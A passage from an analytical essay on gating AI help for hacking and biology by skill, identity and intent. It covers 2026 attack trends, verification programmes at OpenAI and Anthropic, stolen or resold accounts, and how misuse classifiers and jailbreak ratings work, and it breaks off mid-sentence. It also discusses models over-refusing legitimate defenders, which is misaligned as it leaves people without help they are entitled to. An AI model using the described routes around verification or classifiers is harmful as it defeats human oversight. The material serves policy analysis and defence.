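Evidence about real attackers also suggests that skill matters less than it did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. More users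 with low or medium skill were using the model during live attacks, not just to prepare for them.

Anthropic had caught these users and knew enough about them to score them, but it may not have detected the most skilled attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase and that their score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

They found that the most dangerous users stood out by how they organised the model's work. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 had built software that let Claude Code carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. Building such software takes skill, but by the summer of 2026 people could download similar software for free, so less skilled attackers could again use what someone else had written.

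### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Security professionals use software of this kind to red-team their clients' systems. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people misusing it. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. The attacks relied on known weaknesses, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

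The NCSC had previously linked the danger to experts. The Record quoted its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, on the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The November statement was more ambiguous. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as writing that the tools provide "no new capability" but also that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". Schneier's distinction can reconcile the two claims. The tools may give unskilled people abilities that skilled attackers already had, without adding new ones.

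Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. The agent succeeded after 90 minutes. The instructions showed no expertise, but an expert in a hurry might have written the same ones.

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. The daily rate in October was more than seven times the spring rate. Nippon.com adds that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved AI, which is a much weaker claim than a finding that they did.

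The figures count reports from companies, and one attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports. On 13 November, an attack on the Japanese company Plaid caused breaches affecting about 2,200 other companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those had filed a report, this one attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October (2,094). A survey cited by Jiji Press found 52 breaches at providers of business cloud services in November, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. Attackers may therefore have become better at choosing suppliers that hold many companies' data, which would suggest that they are more skilled.

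Some attackers may also have lacked language skills. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes the increase partly to AI's command of Japanese, since the language had made Japanese companies difficult targets for foreign hackers. Nobody designed this barrier as a safeguard. If its disappearance explains much of the increase, many of the new attackers could be experienced hackers who couldn't read Japanese.

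On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI did not identify those responsible or announce arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It also gave no count of incidents, and people still chose the targets and supervised the tools (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments*).

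The warning focused on an open-source testing tool that attackers had begun to misuse within weeks of its release in July. On 8 October the tool disappeared from GitHub, where programmers had been able to download it. A later count found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers rather than attackers, but the count shows that withdrawing a program achieves little once people have copies.

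None of these sources establishes how many of the attackers were novices. A rise in attacks can come from new attackers or from the same ones doing more, and AI makes both easier. Martin reports that the FBI found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using the tool, and state-sponsored groups are not novices. Noisy attacks aren't a reliable sign of inexperience either, because the tools are noisy whoever runs them. The best-supported conclusion is that an attacker no longer needs much skill to exploit a known weakness that the owner hasn't fixed.

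The evidence is also very recent. As recently as 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws.

Another reader of Schneier's essay argued that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter, because a defence that keeps one out will keep them all out. That is roughly true of a well-maintained system when all the attackers use the same tools. But many small organisations were safe mainly because no one had bothered to attack them, and attackers no longer need to be selective when an attempt takes almost no effort.

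### Beginners who defend computers

The people responsible for repairing known weaknesses are often beginners themselves. A small hospital or school may have one administrator who looks after its computers along with other duties. That person can install software and follow instructions but may not know whether a newly announced flaw affects a particular server. Volunteers maintain many widely used programs, and a good programmer may know little about security. When someone reports a flaw, the maintainer often has to reproduce the attack, first to confirm the report and then to check that the repair works. Students also have to practise attacks to learn how to recognise and stop them.

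*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner for almost a year as they used an AI tool made for ethical hackers to try to match the results of 29 people who had entered a security competition the year before. Competitors had to break into practice systems, and RAND used the same kind of task to measure how much AI helps attackers. The same improvement in a novice's score would count as a danger in RAND's trial and as successful teaching in the 2026 study.

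So a safeguard that makes such help hard to get hinders these beginners at least as much as it hinders novice attackers. A student can ask a teacher or try again the next day, but an administrator with an hour before the clinic opens may give up after the second refusal and leave the server as it is. The NCSC's post, as Martin quotes it, warns of an attacker that "never gets tired of asking". An automated attacker can make hundreds of attempts with almost no effort, so added difficulty does not meet Spence's condition.

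Larger organisations can overcome the difficulty by hiring specialists or, in some cases, by getting verified access to models with fewer restrictions. According to DCNN Magazine, the NCSC forecast in 2025 that AI would widen the divide between organisations with the resources to defend themselves and those without. A difficulty barrier adds to that divide because it matters least to organisations that already have experts.

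People usually answer fears about novice attackers by saying that defenders gain from the same tools. Schneier expects models that can find and repair flaws to benefit security enormously. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month. Another of Schneier's readers said that spending six months checking an organisation's code with AI had made it much harder to attack.

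However, an attacker needs only one weakness that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them without breaking anything. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) tests part of the defender's task by comparing people who repair flawed programs with and without AI. No one tells participants the type of flaw or its location. They have 30 minutes to work out what is wrong and can run tests on their repair. In real organisations, someone must also install the repair. CyberScoop reports that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused some of the recent technology outages in the United States. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

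A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the risk of a break-in depends on whether beginners can use AI help. Suppose a small organisation's systems have 20 weaknesses. Its administrator has an 80% chance of repairing each one without AI and a 98% chance with it. Attackers have a 10% chance of finding and exploiting each remaining weakness without AI and a 90% chance with it. If the weaknesses are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is as follows.

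| | Attackers without AI | Attackers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator without AI | 33% | 98% |
| Administrator with AI | 4% | 30% |

A barrier that kept AI from both sides would leave the risk at 33%, slightly higher than if both had it. If the barrier stopped only the administrator, while attackers turned to open-weight models or stolen access, the risk would be 98%. It would also be 98% if the administrator could get AI's help but had no time to use it. The comparison also depends on how much AI helps defenders. If AI raised the administrator's repair rate only to 90%, the risk with AI on both sides would be about 85%, and a barrier that stopped attackers would be well worth having even if the administrator lost AI's help too.

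Some help that beginners need carries little risk. If standard practice prevents nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen, an administrator may mostly need advice on installing updates, closing unused accounts and taking old systems offline, and a model can give that advice to anyone. The conflict is greater for maintainers who have to reproduce an attack and students who have to practise one, because they need the same working code as an attacker.

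## Sorting users by identity

If a maintainer and a criminal need the same working code and are equally good at using it, a company that wants to help only the maintainer must distinguish them by something other than skill. Identity gating distinguishes them by the identity each can prove.

### What a verified identity establishes

An identity check establishes a user's name and, with more work, their employer or university. It doesn't establish their purpose, because a passport is equally valid whether its holder plans to repair a hospital's server or extort money from the hospital. It doesn't test competence either, so legitimate novices can pass as easily as experts. Knowing a user's employer provides some evidence of purpose, since few hospital employees intend to attack the hospital, but a particular user may be an exception.

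A name also makes a user accountable. The company can ban the person as well as the account, and can tell the police whom to look for. An identity check can therefore meet Spence's condition, that a hurdle must be more burdensome for unwanted users, even when both groups have the same skills. Suppose the check costs everyone c in time and money. A malicious user who gives their real name also risks punishment, so their expected cost is

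c + qL,

where q is the chance that someone traces the misuse to them and L is what they would then lose. With invented values of $50 for c, 2% for q and $500,000 for L, verification costs a legitimate user $50 and a malicious one $10,050. That would deter a thief who hoped to make $5,000. It wouldn't deter someone who expected to die in the attack or didn't mind going to prison.

A malicious user may also be able to use another person's verified account. If stealing or buying one costs P, the hurdle is the smaller of P and c + qL, leaving aside the risk that the theft or purchase is traceable. At a price of $300, the hurdle in the example falls from $10,050 to $300. A company that checks identity carefully at sign-up therefore still has to protect the account afterwards.

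### From proof of identity to loss of access

A complete scheme has six steps, though some companies skip or combine them:

1. The applicant proves who they are, usually with a government document.
2. An institution confirms that the applicant works or studies there, and may vouch for them.
3. The applicant declares what they will use the model for.
4. The company assigns a tier of access, which determines which safeguards it relaxes.
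5. The company logs what the user does and looks for signs of misuse.
6. The company withdraws access if the user breaks the rules.

Users can lie about their intended use as easily as they can falsely claim authorisation in a chat, but the company can later compare the use they declared with their behaviour. Proof of identity makes a ban harder to evade, because a user who had never given a name could return with a new account the same day.

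### Three proposals and their reasons

Wybitul prefers sorting users by identity because an ID check or an institutional affiliation comes from outside the chat and is harder to fake than anything a user types. A credential check also applies to every question in a sensitive category, while a filter that judges each question separately can miss a harmful project spread over many ordinary questions.

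In Wybitul's plan, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and each category has its own form of verification. By default, the model refuses questions about this knowledge and shows the user which check would unlock the answer. For moderate risks, an identity service costing less than $2 per user would be enough, mainly because it leaves a record for investigators and deters people who know the record exists. When it is unclear whether an answer is sensitive, the system could provide it but log the exchange more closely.

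Wybitul argues that verification can't make legitimate users worse off if a company asks for it only where the model would otherwise refuse. That is true, but other people could be worse off, because malicious users who pass the check can get answers that the model previously refused to give anyone. Wybitul responds that a company can make the check strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of malicious users, but a stricter check also turns away more legitimate users.

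Wybitul also estimates the effect of a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. It would apply to only 0.85% of queries, compared with about 0.5% that an existing misuse classifier refuses by mistake. But if 5% of users asked all the pathogen questions, and everyone asked the same number of questions overall, the check would apply to 17% of those users' queries. They would have to verify themselves only once, however, so the burden would be small for anyone who could pass.

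Carter and Butchello, writing for NTI, give a different reason. Once someone has downloaded a biological AI tool, its developer can't monitor its use, stop the user from removing its safeguards, or take it back, so the developer's best opportunity to exercise control is before granting access. If people instead use the tool through an interface hosted by the developer, the developer can watch for unusual use and ask less of applicants. Carter and Butchello's tiers reflect this trade-off between vetting and oversight.

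| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

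In this table, a "legitimate" user is someone with a credible tie to an institution or group that has an interest in such tools, which is not the same as someone who means no harm. An institutional email address may be enough to show the tie. To confirm a specific project, the developer might check grant documents or call one of the applicant's colleagues. DNA synthesis companies already make similar checks on customers, though Carter and Butchello note that the companies ask for more when an order resembles a pathogen. Checks at the higher levels need trained staff, which many academic developers lack, so Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that would vet users for many tools.

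In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out that nobody can yet reliably predict from a protein design whether it would be dangerous, and that comparing designs with known pathogens misses those that resemble nothing known. They argue that if a company can't judge the output, it should ask whether it trusts the user. Their model is banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to verify its customers' identities and then watch their transactions.

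Under this plan, a researcher applies through their institution, which confirms their role, vouches for the proposed use and accepts responsibility. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions it trusts and also refuses anyone on government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws. It then screens each design and monitors each user's behaviour over time. For example, screening would flag a design that resembles a viral protein, but a reviewer would let an influenza vaccine researcher continue. The same design would get a closer review if it came from someone who had said they were studying mitochondrial genomes.

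A human would decide whether to suspend a user. Companies would share the names of people and institutions whose access they had revoked, so that a banned user could not move to a competitor. Sharing names would make a ban more serious, but it would also spread mistaken bans to other companies. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each operator.

All three proposals are designs, and none includes an estimate of how many malicious users it would stop. Feldman and colleagues point out that banks check every customer's identity, yet payment systems handle enormous volumes. This is good evidence that people tolerate the checks, but it doesn't show how much crime the checks prevent.

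### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026 and described it as "an identity and trust-based framework". In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said it preferred objective criteria, such as identity verification, to manual decisions because it didn't think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

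The programme is now called Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits to test a system, and gives access to models that OpenAI trained for security.

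OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how much each tier unlocks, using advanced requests such as those for ways to bypass a login or gain greater control of a system. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses most requests of this kind. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%.

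In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. Its current rules let individuals, who must be at least 18, apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says some may have Red as an exception. The gap between the tiers has also grown with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards under Blue, so an individual who has proved their identity may still get the same refusals from them as an anonymous user. Approval for Red doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber, a security model announced on 5 November, which requires a separate approval.

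OpenAI checks individuals' identity through a company called Persona, and the check includes a government document. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers trust signals such as the condition of the user's device. For organisations, OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities and the work they want to do. It also weighs the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so competence can affect a decision even though the programme is mostly about identity. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

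After approval, an administrator still has to enable access for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must turn on Daybreak, which is off by default. OpenAI permits work only on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. It bans users from selling or sharing their access or building it into products for outsiders. OpenAI can't tell from a tester's identity check whether the owner of another system has agreed to a test, so it relies largely on the user's promise and on what it can observe later.

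### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when the company introduced three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, including writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
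| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both kinds of applicant describe their security work. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also state that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and restricts their outgoing network connections. It must provide evidence of expertise, such as certificates or published research. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

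Some uses remain banned in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last ban affects only people who reveal their intent, but the others cover acts that a verified identity doesn't justify. The programme relaxes only the safeguards on hacking, so an approved penetration tester faces the same limits on biology requests as anyone else.

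Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for certain models can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier than the one requested gets the lower tier while the review continues.

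A security firm needs separate approval before using the programme to serve clients, because otherwise an unverified client could get verified access by hiring a verified firm. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and check what they deliver, and the client never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output.

Vetting is more thorough on some plans than on others. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval for Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including people with no security role. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns access by role. For Red Team and Specialized Access, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. If a customer on the Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, exceeds the user limit in those tiers, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls. In the broadest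 tier, Anthropic may therefore know very little about some of the people using the model, even when it knows their company well.

### Access to biological models

Individuals cannot apply on their own behalf through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application for using general models in the life sciences with fewer interruptions. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for an organisation. The research must fit the organisation's mission, and the organisation may use the programme only for approved purposes, which can include vaccine development, public health and supervised scientific education.

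Much of the agreement concerns the organisation's own staff, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected unauthorised access or misuse. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and the organisation generally has to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims over use of the organisation's credentials that broke the terms. These terms give the organisation a financial reason to vet its own researchers, much as Feldman and colleagues propose.

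GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model, has its own trusted-access programme. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for qualified enterprise customers in the United States, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September. OpenAI looks for research with clear public benefit, strong governance and secure control over who uses the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations need an Enterprise or Business agreement, while laboratories at American universities have a separate route.

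Rules that require an institutional affiliation may suit biology better than hacking. Feldman and colleagues argue that people outside research institutions have little reason to use the most powerful biological design tools, since turning a design into anything useful takes a laboratory. By contrast, almost everyone has a computer to defend. The argument is more persuasive for specialised design tools than for general models, which students and curious readers also ask about biology. Feldman and colleagues draw this distinction too.

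### The vetted insider

If the FBI identified the right man, a scientist with a security clearance sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He could have met every criterion that an identity programme checks. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control system fully solves the insider problem, and that a researcher could do honest work while slowly collecting knowledge for a harmful purpose.

Comparing users' behaviour with their declared use works best for catching people who stray outside their field. A mitochondrial researcher who designs viral proteins stands out, but the same work is normal for an influenza researcher. A malicious insider whose work already covers dangerous material therefore has the least need to do anything unusual. Background checks are similarly limited because they reveal past conduct, and a person planning a first crime may have a clean record.

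A cap on users reduces the number of people a company has to trust. Suppose one verified user in 10,000 has harmful aims (an invented figure). A team of 75 would then have less than a 1% chance of including such a person, while a programme of 50,000 would include about five. A cap on each team doesn't limit the number of teams, but a manager can know 75 people and notice when one behaves strangely, which no manager could do for 50,000.

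An insider can also be an institution. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded state could set up a front organisation with real staff and plausible projects. They reply that banks have learned to identify the real owners behind complicated ownership structures, and that the plan is mainly meant to deter lone actors. A front organisation that does some real research would be harder to expose than one that exists only on paper.

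### The stolen or resold account

Proof of identity ties a person to an account on the day of the check but doesn't show who is using the account a month later. Biometric Update distinguishes this initial proof from the protection of later logins. For those logins, OpenAI now relies on a passkey stored on a small physical device, which a thief can't get by tricking the owner into revealing a password.

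OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced in April that individuals using its most permissive security models would need stronger account protection from 1 June. At first, the passkey could be software on a phone or laptop. OpenAI then required hardware keys for individual accounts from 1 September, but existing users had until 1 October. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* describes the key as something "no phishing email can steal".

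The stronger protection also shortens login sessions and alerts the owner to new ones. It disables account recovery by email or text message, so OpenAI can't help users recover an account if they lose all their keys and backups. Organisations could instead state that their own login systems resist phishing. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access from 15 December 2026 and will stop accepting long-lived access keys, which a thief could copy and use from anywhere.

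These measures raise P, the price in the earlier calculation of getting in under another person's name. They raise it mainly for stolen accounts, because an owner who sells access can hand over the device along with the account. OpenAI forbids resale, but the rule works only if the company detects the transfer or the seller fears that it will. The NCSC has already reported attackers using illegally resold access to AI models.

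Limiting how often one person can verify their identity helps against people who sell verified accounts. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that use its models through software, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that each ID could verify only one organisation in 90 days. A willing seller could then verify about four organisations a year instead of hundreds. The limit doesn't stop a buyer who needs only one account and can pay well for it.

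Stolen and resold accounts also weaken accountability. The name in the log is real, but it may belong to a theft victim or to someone who knows nothing about what the buyer did. Investigators who trust the name too much could punish the wrong person, and legitimate users must weigh that risk when they agree to verification.

### The legitimate beginner without an institution

An identity gate can be much easier to pass than a skill gate for an adult who wants to learn security or maintain a small program. Neither OpenAI's Blue tier nor Anthropic's Defense Access requires an individual to hold a certificate. Anthropic explicitly includes volunteer maintainers and bug bounty hunters. It also says that nobody needs verification to review code or fix known problems, which covers much of what a beginner does.

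The remaining obstacles have little to do with skill. OpenAI requires a paid plan and a hardware key, and excludes anyone under 18, including school students who compete in security contests. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work, which someone who hasn't started may find hard to do. Even its two-day target is too slow for an administrator who has an hour to repair a server and didn't apply beforehand. FIDO Alliance reports that OpenAI is tightening restrictions on high-risk jurisdictions, which may affect honest people who live there.

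An invented example with the same million users, 100 of them malicious, shows how an identity check might compare with the earlier skill gate at d = 1. If 95% of legitimate users can pass the check, it refuses about 50,000 of them. If it also stops half of the malicious users, it refuses 1,000 legitimate users for each malicious user it stops, compared with about 6,800 for the skill gate. But it lets 50 malicious users through instead of ten, and nobody has measured what share of malicious users such checks stop.

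Automatic checks can go wrong even for people who meet the requirements. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports losing Blue access after more than a month because of a fault that OpenAI confirmed. The user then failed a new verification, and support staff said they couldn't change the result. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user completed the identity form but got a message that didn't specify whether the problem was their identity or their account. Both cases are self-reported, and people with working access have little reason to post, so the threads don't show how common such failures are.

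OpenAI's use of objective criteria instead of manual decisions can keep staff from favouring applicants they know, but an applicant who is wrongly excluded may find that nobody has the power to overrule the criteria. One of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed recommended having a person evaluate what each applicant provides. That would help applicants with unusual circumstances, although it costs more and allows personal bias.

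Beginners with no institution have a harder time in biology, because neither of OpenAI's biology programmes accepts individual applications. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider, and would treat a refusal as a sign of risk. But an institution may refuse only because the applicant has no contacts there, or because it doesn't want the liability. A self-taught researcher in a country with few universities could therefore look suspicious for reasons unrelated to their intentions.

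Money can remove some of these barriers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in September 2026 to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. This may help a hospital or water company that can't afford specialists. It does less for someone who lacks a qualifying organisation or an acceptable document.

### Privacy objections

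Verification links a person's legal name to the questions they ask. A security researcher's questions may describe unrepaired flaws, so a leaked log could help attackers. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that some scientists might withhold identifying information for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Another noted that international users might find it hard to participate if an American government body ran the platform.

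Wybitul accepts that linking identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and systems that let a company study usage while protecting individuals' privacy. Such systems can reveal general patterns of misuse, but to hold a user accountable in a serious case, someone must be able to connect a request to the person who made it. A company can limit who may make that connection and when, but making it impossible would remove the main deterrent that a verified name provides.

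Feldman and colleagues reply that the added burden is small, since researchers already go through institutional approvals and bank customers already accept monitoring. This addresses inconvenience better than privacy. A bank's records show what a customer paid for, while a chatbot's logs may show half-formed ideas and mistakes. A university could reduce part of the exposure by checking a user's passport itself and giving the AI company only a confirmation, but the company would still have the logs.

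Both AI companies limit the usual option of leaving no record. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, under which the company keeps no copy of a customer's requests. It gave the reason in April, when it warned that it might restrict permissive models where it couldn't see the user or the purpose of a request. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Anthropic would then hold less sensitive material, but the organisations would still have to keep the records, and individual researchers on personal plans wouldn't have this option.

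## Sorting requests by intent

Intent gating judges a user's purpose from what they type and do. A verified name doesn't reveal purpose, and many chatbot users never give one. Purpose is what separates malicious users from legitimate ones, so in principle this method works however skilled either group is. The evidence can be a reason the user states, the content of a single request, or conduct over time, and these differ mainly in how hard they are to fake.

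| Evidence of purpose | Example from a legitimate user | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | "This is my own server" | One sentence |
| Content of one request | Asking how to repair a flaw as well as where it is | Some care with wording |
| Conduct over time | Months of repairs to the same program | Months of real work, or the price of someone else's account |

Stated reasons can still help in judging intent. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company accepts that the model usually can't check what users say about themselves. It still wants the model to treat unverified reasons as making a harmful reading more or less likely. Anthropic adds that people who lie to get help take on part of the responsibility for the result, which is fair as a point about blame but doesn't prevent the harm.

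A stated bad purpose is better evidence than a stated good one, because few people have a reason to invent a bad one. In one of the constitution's examples, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want the knife to kill their sister. Claude may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user then claims to have been joking. This rule mostly catches careless or impulsive people, since a practised attacker would leave out the reason.

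### How a classifier turns text into a decision

Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests and also runs misuse classifiers as a separate check. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one of these classifiers. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should permit and what it should catch, and asked experts for comments. They then prepared new training examples based on the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught what it should.

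A classifier of this kind typically gives each request or answer a score, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Some systems use two checks. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a detector reads Claude Opus 5's internal activity on every request and passes anything it flags to a second check. The first check can then flag too many requests, because the second can clear those flagged by mistake. But a harmful request that the first check misses never reaches the second.

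The threshold determines how the errors fall. Suppose that a classifier scores 1,000 legitimate requests about security and 100 malicious ones, with these invented results:

| Block scores above | Legitimate requests refused | Malicious requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 of 1,000 | 40 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 40 of 1,000 | 15 of 100 |
| 0.2 | 100 of 1,000 | 5 of 100 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops ten more malicious requests and refuses 60 more legitimate ones. Only a classifier that better separates malicious requests from legitimate ones can reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic may have achieved this when it revised its classifier in August 2026. In the company's tests, the revision cut the biology requests that Claude Fable 5 handed to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic reported that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research,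 but gave no figure for what it missed, so some of the reduction could have come from a more lenient boundary.

Anthropic's term "false positive" also differs from a false refusal, because it covers only cases where the classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. In August that scope still included virology, toxicology and molecular design, whoever was asking. When the classifier blocked a vaccine researcher's question about virology, it turned away a legitimate user, but by Anthropic's definition this was not a false positive. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and said it would offer verified researchers another route.

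### Beginners' wording and professionals' wording

Skill affects how people write, so it can affect a misuse classifier's scores even though the classifier doesn't measure it. A small shop owner may ask how to hack their own website to see whether it is safe. A professional with the same worry may ask for help validating a reported flaw before releasing a fix. If "hack" appeared mostly in harmful training examples, the shop owner's request would probably get the higher misuse score.

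Beginners also need more detail than experts. The constitution suggests that Claude can explain which household chemicals people shouldn't mix, but should hesitate over a request for detailed, step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases. That makes sense for gases because someone who wants to avoid an accident doesn't need a method. But in computer security, a request for every step may only show that the person has never done the job. An expert can ask for just the piece they're missing, and that request looks less alarming but may be more dangerous.

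Professional language doesn't always help legitimate users get an answer. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused more often when students mentioned their authorisation. Professionals also work closer to dangerous material than beginners do, so they may trigger classifiers more often. It is therefore unclear whether the safeguards hinder legitimate beginners or professionals more.

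Sorting requests by intent favors skilled attackers over unskilled ones. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biological tasks look like ordinary research. To do that, an attacker has to know what ordinary research looks like, which a novice may not. Screening for intent can therefore end up selecting for skill, because it admits people who can describe a believable project.

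The same is true of resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes rating a jailbreak's severity partly by how hard it is to find and use. One that takes skilled prompting, many retries or specialist knowledge scores low, while one that works on the first try or is already widely known scores high. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but a low score can depend on most attackers lacking a skill, and it has to rise if a skilled person publishes the method.

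### Prohibited uses and dual-use work

Anthropic bases some decisions on the type of request rather than a guess about the individual user. Its July 2026 help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, divides the hacking requests that Anthropic blocks into two categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, are almost always malicious and have little or no legitimate defensive application. High-risk dual-use work includes exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive security tools, which defenders also do.

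Claude blocks both categories by default. Users can apply for access to the dual-use category through the Cyber Verification Program, but approval does not unblock the prohibited category. This division saves effort on requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make, and it limits what an attacker can get from a stolen verified account. But it can also block legitimate work. A hospital's security team might want imitation ransomware to test whether its backups work, and it could not get access through the ordinary application, whatever evidence of good purpose it provided.

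The categories also don't settle where a particular request belongs. A classifier still has to distinguish code that copies a company's files to a backup from code that steals them. Anthropic warned on the July page that approved users may still be blocked from doing legitimate work, and repeated the warning when it introduced its three tiers of access in October.

### Everyone who might send the same message

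For borderline requests that reach the model itself, Anthropic's constitution instead asks Claude to imagine that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. Some may mean harm, but most who ask the question about household chemicals are probably curious or worried about safety. Because so many people write to Claude, Anthropic calls Claude's decisions "more like policies than individual choices" and suggests that Claude look for the best response to everyone who might plausibly send the message.

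Anthropic doesn't turn this into a formula, but a simple version of the reasoning is easy to write down. Let p be the share of senders who would use the answer to cause harm, H the average harm that the answer would add for each of them, and B the average benefit to every other sender. Answering does more good than harm if

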